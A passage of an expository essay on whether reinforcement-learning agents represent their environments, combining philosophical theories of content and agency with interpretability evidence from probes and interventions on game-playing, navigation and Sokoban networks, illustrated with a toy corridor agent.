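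Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs selectively through a process that was sensitive to their instrumental value. This rules out a network trained by supervised learning to copy every move of a reinforcement learner. Its moves are just as useful, but its training only compared them with the reinforcement learner's moves. Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we might reasonably call acting for reasons.

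There are good reasons to be cautious about the word "agent", however. Researchers were already calling trained policies agents in the mid-1990s, before the deep learning era, so the convention doesn't rest on any discovery about how large networks work inside. We can't tell from the word whether a network computes its policy by searching through possible futures or with a collection of simple reactions.

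This caution is compatible with most of Butlin's argument. Butlin defines agency by how a system acquired its dispositions, and says that having a goal in this sense differs from having a goal in mind. The corridor agent can be an agent by that definition even if nothing inside it represents a goal. Butlin is right that the two kinds of training produce behaviour for different reasons, but we would need to examine the network to find out whether it plans.

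The difference between supervised and reinforcement learning also matters less for representation than for agency. AlexNet, a supervised network, has the function of labelling pictures, and its inner states can help it label them correctly or cause it to mislabel them. Reinforcement learning differs in that it can give a network the function of reaching outcomes in an environment over many steps.

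### Whether existing theories fit artificial networks

In *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Coelho Mollo considers three options for a theory of representation in AI systems. Existing theories might apply as they stand, which Coelho Mollo thinks unlikely. They might apply with changes, which is plausible, though it is unclear what the changes would be and whether they would work. Or AI systems might need a substantially different theory, which Coelho Mollo thinks could be fruitful but carries a risk. If the new theory also appealed to information and selection, it might turn out to be a revised version of the old ones. If it didn't, researchers would have less reason to study AI systems with the methods of cognitive science.

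Coelho Mollo doubts existing theories for two reasons. The first is that most current AI systems learn from texts and photographs that people produced, so they have no direct causal contact with the world. Their inner states might represent only human representations.

This challenge is much weaker against an agent that acts in a simulated world. DQN receives the pixels of a game screen, sends back joystick moves and learns from changes in the score. It has causal contact with an environment, though only a simulated one, because the state of the game causes its inputs and its moves change that state, with no human description in between.

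Its content, if it has any, is therefore about the simulation. If one of DQN's inner states stands for the position of a ball, that ball is a pattern in the memory of the computer running the game. If the corridor exists only in a program, h can stand for the value of a variable that records the agent's cell. These are real states of a machine outside the network. The network can represent them correctly or incorrectly, and this affects its reward.

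A simulation that people built to resemble a particular office building is a harder case, because the simulation is itself a human representation. But the feedback in training comes from the simulated building. If a door is on the left in the simulation and on the right in the real building, training rewards the agent for going left. Learning therefore gives the agent functions that concern the simulation. If engineers then put the network in a robot and intend it to find its way around the real building, it may also acquire a function by design, provided it can navigate the building robustly. Further training in the real building could give it a learned function that concerns that building. Williams describes systems that act in a virtual environment, such as a web browser, as an intermediate case. Some of their actions, such as ordering a parcel, have effects beyond the browser.

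The second challenge is that networks don't undergo natural selection, and their training may not be learning, or at least not the kind that can ground representational functions. This is a serious problem for theories that accept only natural selection as a source of functions. Shea also accepts learning, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, conclude that the lack of an evolutionary past need not be a decisive obstacle for AI models. Training can ground functions if past outcomes explain the network's present disposition, and in reward training they do. A critic could object that a network doesn't learn, because a separate program calculates the changes to its weights, whereas a rat's brain changes itself. But natural selection also operates from outside the organism, and it still produces functions.

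Wu (2026) objects more broadly, in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, that the main philosophical theories can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. In Dretske's theory, a system learns to respond to an inner state because of what the state indicates. Wu argues that this presupposes a system already organised in the right way. The presupposition seems harmless for reward training, because an engineer can give the corridor agent a unit that its pushes affect, a connection from that unit to its actions, and a rule for changing the weights, all without saying what anything stands for. However, Wu wants to explain a more demanding kind of representation, in which the system's own organisation registers failures, and reward training doesn't guarantee that.

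A theory like Shea's needs little or no change to apply to an agent trained by reward in a simulated world, though a theory based only on natural selection would need substantial change. Neither challenge is a reason to develop a new theory for this kind of system.

### A network without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks and talks like the original but has no history of evolution or learning. If functions depend on history, and content depends on functions, Swampman's inner states are not about anything.

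The same problem arises for networks, though not for ordinary copies of trained networks. Such a copy has its weights because the original's actions brought reward. Shea's definition of a robust outcome applies to lineages as well as individuals, so it is reasonable to treat the copy as inheriting the original's functions.

A network whose weights arose by chance is closer to Swampman. Four numbers specify the corridor agent's behaviour: the starting value of h, the amount it rises, the amount it falls and the value at which the agent eats. If a computer picks each of these at random from ten values, it will produce this agent about once in 10,000 attempts. The chance agent will do whatever the trained one does, but on Shea's account it has no task function, so it isn't making a mistake when it eats in an empty cell. Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

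Shea makes this consequence easier to accept by pointing out that a swamp creature would soon acquire functions by learning or by doing things that keep it alive. But a frozen network can't learn, and Shea's survival condition applies only to organisms. The chance agent could therefore run for years without acquiring a function, unless someone adopted it for a purpose. If a researcher generates 10,000 random agents, tests them and keeps the one that finds the food, that agent is in use because of what it did, and the researcher has given it a task.

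The philosopher David Papineau replies to the original case that our notion of content depends on history because content does in the actual world, where there are no swamp creatures. This reply is less convincing for small networks, which anyone can generate at random. Shea's reply doesn't depend on how rare such cases are. In nature, robust outcomes tend to go together with a history that stabilised them and with inner workings suited to producing them. Shea argues that this combination makes explanations in terms of content so informative, but the chance agent lacks the history.

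We could still predict the chance agent's behaviour by treating it like the trained one, so the theoretical drawback of Shea's view seems minor. The practical drawback is that nobody can work out a network's functions from its weights alone. To decide what h is for, we need to know what earned reward during training, where the food was, and whether a push ever failed to move the agent.

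## Find an inner state that mirrors the environment

We can learn from the training history which features of the environment affected reward, and so which ones an inner state could usefully track. We then have to find out whether any state does track them. The corridor agent has only one unit, so we can inspect it directly. A large network has thousands of units, which researchers usually search with a probe.

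### Training a probe and checking it

A researcher first chooses a quantity, such as the agent's cell. While the agent acts, the researcher records its activations at each step along with the true value of the quantity, and then fits the probe to part of these recordings. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For the corridor agent, the best linear probe is

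cell = 5 × h

The researcher then tests the probe on recordings that played no part in the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any examples it has already met. A common score is

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means the probe is always right, 0 means it does no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means it does worse than that.

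A high score means little without comparisons. Suppose we fit a probe to the corridor agent's raw input, coding its latest push as 1 for right, −1 for left and 0 before any push. On an ordinary run, this probe predicts cell 1 when the agent is in cell 1, and cell 3 when it is in cell 2, 3 or 4, yet it scores 0.6. We might also fit a probe to a unit in an untrained network. Imagine that random weights make this unit start at 0.1, rise by 0.03 with each push right and fall by 0.01 with each push left. Ordinary runs contain no pushes left, so a probe can read the cell from this unit perfectly.

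The untrained unit does worse if we test the same probes on a run in which a random push moves the agent left from cell 2 back to cell 1 before it goes on to the food.

| What the probe reads | Score on ordinary runs | Score on the run with a push left |
|---|---|---|
| Latest push only | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Untrained unit | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| h | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Test data are therefore most useful when they include situations that separate the chosen quantity from others that usually accompany it.

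Another check is to shuffle the labels. We could relabel cells 1 to 4 as 2, 4, 1 and 3, and fit new probes to the wrong labels. A linear probe on h now scores 0, so its earlier success depended on the order of h's values. But a probe that can store a separate answer for each value of h scores 1 with either set of labels, so its success shows only that h differs from cell to cell.

These checks concern labels, whereas structural resemblance concerns relations. In the corridor agent, the gap between two values of h is always 0.2 times the gap between the cells:

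|h(i) − h(j)| = 0.2 × |i − j|

Cells 1 and 4, for example, are three apart, and their values of h differ by 0.6. Another agent might have five units, with a different one on in each cell. A linear probe with weights from 1 to 5 would decode the cell perfectly, but any two of this agent's states are equally far apart, so the distances between them don't match distances in the corridor. The states might still resemble the corridor in how they follow one another, since each push right switches off one unit and switches on the next. To find that resemblance, we would have to study how the activations change over time.

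### Chess and Hex

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, which a separate search procedure uses to look ahead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) investigates whether the network had nevertheless come to encode concepts that human players use.

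They took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation has separate terms for things like king safety, and wrote another 116 themselves. They then fitted a probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in training. A layer has 16,384 activations, so they used linear probes with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. For concepts with a continuous value, they fitted each probe to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

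Once training had reached 64,000 of the million training steps, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position from the tenth layer with an r² above 0.75. The r² was very low early in training and began to climb substantially only after 16,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results. As controls, McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input and to random targets. Many concepts were easier to read from the inner layers than from the input.

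A chess network's input contains the whole position, so no layer can add information about it. If a simple probe works better on a layer than on the input, the layer has only put the information into a form that the probe can read, and that may also be easier for later layers to use. Similarly, an encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original, but we can't see what is in it.

Some concepts became harder to read in later layers. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information for an intermediate calculation and then discards it or stores it in a more complicated form. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed this information.

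McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In twelve of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to allow for a capture in the middle of an exchange, because its search follows the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network does need to allow for such captures. The network therefore seems to encode a quantity that usually agrees with Stockfish's score but differs from it for a good reason. We should be careful about naming a state after the quantity a researcher happened to probe for.

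The chess study could not show that the network uses any of these concepts to choose its moves. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* by adding tests of behaviour. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent that played the board game Hex on a nine-by-nine board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build a chain across the board wins. The study used nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other and connect the pieces.

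For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way. The shuffled boards contained the same information but made no sense as Hex positions. Probes did better on the real boards, so the network's activations reflected the game and not just the arrangement of pieces.

The behavioural tests put the agent in positions where it would win if it completed the pattern and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help a player connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. It still wasted moves on them in a quarter of those tests, and the probes for dead cells were also less accurate.

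This agreement between probes and behaviour is encouraging, but the agent's play began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probes' results did. Lovering and colleagues think that the search procedure found the patterns first and that the network learned them later, as it was trained to imitate the search. If so, an agent can play as though it recognises a bridge before its network encodes one in a form the probe can detect. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent misplayed a pattern on the boards where the probe failed to detect it.

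The same study tested relations directly. The network receives the board as a flat list of cells that doesn't indicate which cells touch. Lovering and colleagues measured how similar each cell's first-layer weights were to every other cell's. By the fifteenth of 20 training checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. The match later became exact, then slipped slightly. This is better evidence of structural resemblance than a successful probe for bridges, because the similarities among the weights match a whole system of neighbour relations. The weights stay the same from move to move, so they could be the vehicle for a representation of the board's layout, but not of the current position.

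### Beliefs about what the agent can't see

A chess network sees the whole board, but many agents have to work out the state of their environment from incomplete observations. The best they can do is to keep a probability for each possible state, known as a belief state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, an ideal reasoner updates its belief in state i by Bayes' rule:

b_t(i) ∝ P(o_t | s_t = i) × Σ_j P(s_t = i | s_{t−1} = j, a_{t−1}) × b_{t−1}(j)

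The sum is the probability that the agent has arrived in state i, given where it might have been and what it did. The term before it adjusts this for how likely the observation is in that state. The sign ∝ means the results must then be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that pushes in the corridor move the agent only 80 per cent of the time, and that a bell rings half the time in cell 3 and never in the other cells. The agent starts in cell 1, pushes right twice and hears nothing. The pushes alone give probabilities of 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64 for cells 1, 2 and 3. Silence halves the figure for cell 3, and rescaling gives about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The corridor agent's h would be 0.6 after two pushes, which corresponds to cell 3 and cannot encode the uncertainty.

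Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, tested whether networks learn to compute beliefs without being trained to. They based two tasks on an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and received a drop of liquid as a reward between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The reward always came in one version but was omitted on a tenth of the trials in the other, so a mouse that had waited a long time in that version should have begun to suspect that no reward would come.

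The recurrent networks had 50 units and used prediction errors like those in the corridor to learn to predict future reward. They took no actions, so we can't learn from them whether a belief-like state would guide behaviour. But the tasks are simple enough that researchers can calculate the correct beliefs exactly, as 25 probabilities at each moment, and compare them with the networks' activations.

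A linear readout of the trained networks explained 61 per cent of the variance in the beliefs in the version where reward was certain and 67 per cent in the other. The same readout on untrained networks explained 38 and 41 per cent. The networks had to output only one number, so the improvement isn't a trivial effect of the training target. But more than half of the match was present before training, and a researcher without the untrained control would have attributed the whole match to learning.

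A further test weakened the decoding evidence. Hennig and colleagues took networks with carefully chosen random weights and trained only the final step, which turns activations into a reward prediction. These networks predicted reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and their activations also allowed a linear readout to recover the beliefs. A large enough random network responds to each event in so many different ways that a readout can extract almost any required signal from its activations.

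The networks' behaviour over time separated the trained networks from the random ones much better. In the task with missing rewards, a correct belief returns to the resting state that precedes the next odour about 15 time steps after an odour with no reward, and sooner after a reward. Every fully trained network likewise took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. The best of the random networks took around 200 steps to settle after an odour and, on average, just as long after a reward. So although the random networks contained the information, only the trained ones matched the way beliefs change from one state to the next.

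Training for reward doesn't always produce such a match, however. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units could predict reward accurately, though the full beliefs were hard to read from them. The reason is that the correct prediction is a weighted sum of the beliefs:

V_t = Σ_k V(k) × b_t(k)

V(k) is the value of state k. A network that tracks this total doesn't need to keep the 25 probabilities that go into it. This is a reason not to assume that an agent must represent its environment in full because it performs well. Poldrack makes a related argument in *The physics of representation* (2020), that any system that behaves intelligently must have inner states that reflect the structure of the world, since there are far too many possible situations to memorise. That is plausible, but a system can also avoid memorising every situation by tracking only the structure that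 affects its reward.

### Grid-like units

Researchers have also looked for inner states that resemble those in animal brains. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, and each one fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the ground. Neuroscientists think they help an animal track its position from its own movements, and perhaps work out the direct route to a goal.

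In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track its position in a simulated square arena from its speed and turning. This part of the training was supervised, with the network learning to reproduce the correct activity of a set of artificial place cells and head-direction cells at every step. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units developed grid-like firing. Grid-like firing also developed in all 100 repeat runs, but it required regularisation such as dropout, which randomly silenced half the units in that layer at each step.

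Banino and colleagues then connected a network of this kind to a second recurrent network, which chose the agent's actions and learned from reward. The second network received the current grid code and the code from the last time the agent had reached the goal. Reward trained only this second network. The grid-like units came from supervised learning, so it would be a mistake to cite them as having emerged from reward. The agent took shortcuts in a version of Tolman's maze, where it scored about twice as much as an agent with place cells instead.

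When the team replaced the goal code with the code for a random location, the agent went straight there and circled around. The *Supplemental Information for Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018) reports that agents scored an average of 126.1 when the team silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal code, and 152.5 when it silenced a random quarter. The difference may have been fairly small because the networks had trained with the incomplete code and could have adapted to it. Grid-like units seem to have mattered more to this agent than other units, but it could still find its way without many of them.

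The main criticism was about where the grids came from. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, varying the architecture, the learning settings and the form of the correct answers. Most learned the task, with errors below ten centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit that passed the test to count as having them.

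The form of the target outputs mattered most. Networks developed grids when the target for each place was a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition with a carefully chosen shape, but not when they had to output coordinates or a simple bump. The bump's width also determined the grid's spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers had in effect built the grids into the task, and that these models would probably never have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them. They repeated the challenge in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023).

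*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of why grid cells exist, gives a more favourable assessment. It accepts that a pattern in a trained network may result from any of several choices about architecture, training or regularisation, and that testing them all is often hard. But it finds that several models now share a small set of principles, and concludes that grid cells are the most efficient code for updating a position from movement. Random place cells with several firing fields would be a more efficient code for position alone.

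This dispute matters a great deal for claims about the brain but much less for deciding whether a network represents its location. Nearly all the networks in the large survey tracked their position accurately, whether or not any unit looked like a grid cell. A representation of place has to resemble places, but it needn't resemble the grid cells a rat uses to represent them.

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) describes navigating agents that learned entirely from reward. The agents had to reach a hidden target in a simulated maze where a short cut was sometimes open. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, and they saw only the distance and colour of the walls along twelve lines of sight. Some of the 64 units in the recurrent layer came to respond to particular regions, such as one corner or the corridor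 leading to the target. These responses became stable early in training, while the agents kept getting better at using the short cut.

Activity across the whole layer also differed depending on which route the agent was going to take, even where the two routes passed through similar places, and the difference grew with training. This might only have reflected the pink wall that the agent saw when the short cut was closed, which would also have led it to take the long way round. Liu and Borisyuk therefore repeated the comparison using only runs in which the short cut was open, and the difference still increased as the agents improved. The result about routes is more interesting than the one about regions, because an agent could respond to a region just by responding to the walls it sees there.

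### Why a match is not enough

We can nearly always find some mapping between a network and its environment, so resemblance is easy to find. Suppose that a unit takes the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 in cells 1 to 5 of the corridor. These values are in no sensible order, but we could define a relation that holds between 0.2 and 0.9, between 0.9 and 0.1, and so on. That relation would match "is immediately to the left of" perfectly, but the match would be useless as evidence of representation, because we copied the relation from the order of the cells.

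We can avoid this by choosing a relation, such as "is greater than", before looking at the data. Even then, a search of a large network can find accidental matches. Five different values can occur in 120 orders, and two of these, steadily rising and steadily falling, would match the order of the cells. In a network of 600 units with values in random order, we should expect about ten units to match by chance. The equal spacing of h would be much less likely to occur by chance. Researchers who search a large network should therefore report how many units and relations they checked, and confirm any match on new data.

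The difficulty remains when researchers compare whole patterns of activity. Poldrack points out that there is no single correct way to measure how similar two patterns are, or to reduce them to a few dimensions. Two legitimate methods can give different results for the same activity. Neuroscientists can reduce a related problem by putting several correlated features into one statistical model and estimating what each explains on its own. But the model covers only the features that someone thought to include, and the network may be responding to one that was left out.

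Even if an inner state really does mirror the environment, the network may not use it. A successful probe therefore can't replace an intervention, in which researchers change the state to see how the change affects behaviour.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a state that the network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, one linear and one highly non-linear. The network got both right on every new example. But in the layer just before the output, the linear feature accounted for more than half of the variation in activity, and the non-linear one for only about 5 per cent.

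Common analysis methods treat variation as a sign of importance, so they would reveal the simple feature and largely miss the difficult one. They would also make this network look very similar to one that could compute only the simple feature. The simple feature accounts for more of the variation partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and training the difficult feature first narrowed the gap. A non-linear feature can also take several forms inside a network, which spreads it across more dimensions. These were supervised networks doing an artificial task, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases across different architectures and training methods, and there is no obvious reason why agents trained by reward would not have them.

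Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case. Every step of the calculation uses the hidden information, yet a simple probe would not find it. Trained networks are unlikely to work like this, partly because such calculations are very slow. But the example shows that a network could contain information, and even use it, when a probe fails to find it.

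Interventions don't fully solve this problem either, because researchers usually choose which states to change using the same kinds of analysis. If the analysis found only the simple feature, an intervention could confirm that this feature affects behaviour without revealing the other one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers can notice when the states they have found don't account for all of it.

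## Test whether behaviour depends on the resemblance

A probe can't distinguish h from a copy that no action depends on, because the two units have the same values on every run. We can tell them apart by intervening, since deleting the copy wouldn't change what the agent does.

### Removing, swapping and writing

The simplest intervention removes a state's information, usually by setting the state to zero or to its average. If we hold h at 0.5, its average on an ordinary run, the agent pushes right indefinitely and never eats. So the agent needs h to eat, but we still don't know what h contributes, because damage to many parts of the network would also stop the agent from eating.

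A swap replaces a state's value with the value it had in another situation. If we replace the agent's 0.6 in cell 3 with 0.4, the value from cell 2, it pushes right twice more and eats in cell 5, one cell too far. If we put 0.6 into an agent in cell 2, it eats in cell 3, one cell short. The size and direction of these errors match the difference between the agent's real cell and the cell that normally goes with the swapped value. As a control, we can swap values between two situations where the agent is in the same cell but took different routes there, which should change nothing.

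Researchers can also write in a value they choose. If they set h to 0.8 in cell 2, the agent eats there. This is useful for testing contents that are hard to arrange in the environment, but the network may never produce the chosen value by itself.

### Breaking the match

Setting h to 0.8 shows that h controls eating, but not that h represents anything. Pushing a gun's firing pin forward would show in the same way that the pin controls firing. The edit changes one value but not the relations among the values. Gładziejewski requires the agent's success to depend on those relations, so we should be able to control that success by altering the vehicle, the object or both.

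To test this, we can halve the amount that h changes with each push, from 0.2 to 0.1. A difference of 0.2 now corresponds to two pushes, so h no longer matches distance in the corridor. The agent needs six pushes instead of three to bring h from 0.2 to 0.8. The first four take it to cell 5, and the last two press it against the far wall, where it eats and gets no reward.

We can then restore the match by changing the corridor. If we lengthen it and put the food in cell 7, six pushes from the start, the agent with the halved step finds the food again, while the original agent stops three cells short.

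| Change in h per push | Food three pushes away | Food six pushes away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Eats the food | Eats three cells short of it |
| 0.1 | Eats at the far wall | Eats the food |

The agent fails after either change alone but succeeds after both together. We couldn't explain this pattern if h were merely a switch that triggered eating. The result shows that the agent's success depends on a match between h and something outside the network. It doesn't settle whether h stands for cells or for pushes, since each push moves the agent one cell.

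### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind on a network trained by reward. The network had 3.5 million weights, and another team had trained it to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner.

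About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly match the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 channels in which high values followed the cheese from place to place. They then swapped the activations of these channels between mazes and recorded the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

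The 40 per cent is a better result than it seems, because the right move may be the same when the cheese is in a new place. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

Mini and colleagues also steered the network by setting one of 32,768 activations to 5.5. The network often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The edits were not responsible for all of this, since the unedited network already tended to visit squares near its usual path to the corner. Squares far from that path were also harder to steer it to.

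In a further experiment, Mini and colleagues left the cheese in the maze and changed only the network's activations. They calculated how the activations differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference. This made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the same difference had no effect, so the method could weaken cheese-seeking but not strengthen it.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

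*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is a more thorough study. It concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. This version had four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board.

The network had three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it ran its recurrent computation three times before each move. It learned from reward over 250 million steps, without a built-in world model or search procedure. Yet it solved more puzzles when it had to wait a few steps before moving, as we would expect if it used the time to plan. Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard for planning, which requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use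 them to guide its actions.

The two concepts they looked for were the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both concern the future, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the game.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes with just 160 weights to predict these labels from a square's 32 activations. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. In the test games, these probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network seems to store its information about a square at that square's own position in the layer.

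When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a few mistakes. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network's initial plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. As the computation continued, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided this. The arrows also became more accurate on average when the agent had to stand still for five steps at the start of a game. The examples of changing plans show that the network can revise a plan, but they come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

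To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They tried to make the agent take the long route by adding probe vectors to its activations. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They used two sets of 200 levels, one with routes for the agent and one with routes for a box, and made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

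An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. As a control, the researchers added vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar size. They repeated everything with five trained and five random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
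|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because there are only two routes and almost any disturbance along the short one can send the agent the other way. Their success also varied widely between probes. Without this control, the 56 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer would look more impressive than it is. The results for the agent's own route, and for boxes in the third layer, are much stronger.

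When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. They suggest that the network plans the agent's route largely by ruling squares out, and relies less on this when planning where to push boxes.

These interventions show that the agent acts on the plans, but in these levels it could succeed by either route. Another experiment comes closer to testing whether success depends on the plan's fit with the board. In 200 further levels, one box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. Without intervention, the agent always pushed the first box onto its target, which blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. Writing into the plan a direction that took the agent into the corridor, or one that moved the box out of the way, gave the agent a plan that suited the board,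 and it then solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

The closest equivalent of halving h's step would be to shift all the activations in a layer by one square relative to the board. If the network relies on the match between positions in the layer and squares on the board, the agent's moves should go wrong in a way that matches the shift. The architecture makes this match likely even before training, because each layer has the same eight-by-eight layout as the board. The arrows are therefore more interesting evidence of what training added, and later research has reconstructed much of the circuit that produces them.

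### When a network implements an algorithm

So far, each test has concerned one state or one kind of plan. Researchers may also want to know whether a network carries out a whole algorithm, with several variables that affect one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this in terms of interventions. A network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that interventions on the two have matching effects:

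τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every intervention in an agreed set, and each variable in the algorithm must correspond to a separate part of the network.

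The corridor agent implements an algorithm with one inner variable, p, which starts at 1, rises by 1 with each push right and falls by 1 with each push left. The algorithm pushes right if p is below 4, eats if p is 4 and pushes left if p is above 4. We translate h into p with p = 5h. Suppose we set h to 0.6 when the agent is in cell 2. The network pushes right once, h reaches 0.8, and the agent eats. If we make the corresponding change in the algorithm by setting p to 3, it also pushes right once, then eats because p is 4.

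Variables are rarely so easy to find in larger networks. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two answers. No group of units corresponded to the answer for a single pair, but researchers found a correspondence after rotating the activation space so that each new axis combined several units.

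The method they used, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by searching for axes along which swapping activations between two inputs changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The usual score is the percentage of swaps on new examples that produce the predicted output.

Geiger and colleagues connect this definition to Harding's three conditions for representation, which are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. For example, the variable for whether the second pair matches carries information because its value normally agrees with the facts about that pair. The algorithm uses this information, since it needs the value to give the right answer. The variable can also misrepresent the pair. If we set it to "different" when the pair matches, the final answer will be wrong too. If a network implements the algorithm, the part that corresponds to this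 variable has the same causal role and can inherit its content.

This argument assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. The corridor algorithm is the same whether we describe p as the agent's cell or as one more than its net number of pushes to the right, so we can't determine which of these h represents from causal abstraction alone.

Misrepresentation is also harder to establish in a real network than in the algorithm. Suppose a network follows the pair-matching algorithm except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. Judged against the pair-matching algorithm, the network misrepresents that pair. But a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, and judged against that algorithm, the network makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues recognise that we can speak of error here only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite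 its worse fit. Shea's task functions give a good reason to prefer it. If training rewarded correct answers, an exception that produces a wrong answer is a failure, even if a more complicated algorithm describes it exactly.

### Edited activations that never occur naturally

An intervention may put a network into a state that it would never reach on its own. The agent's response might then tell us nothing about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that three common intervention methods produced such states.

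Even swapping values between natural states can produce unnatural ones, because two values that each occur naturally may never occur together. Suppose that a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. If we combine the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top, the result lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues give a small example of how this can mislead. Three units feed into a total, and a positive total means the input belongs to class A. Classes A and B have two inputs each. The researchers calculate the difference between the two classes' average activations in the layer below and add it to the activations for each B input.

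| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B, unedited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

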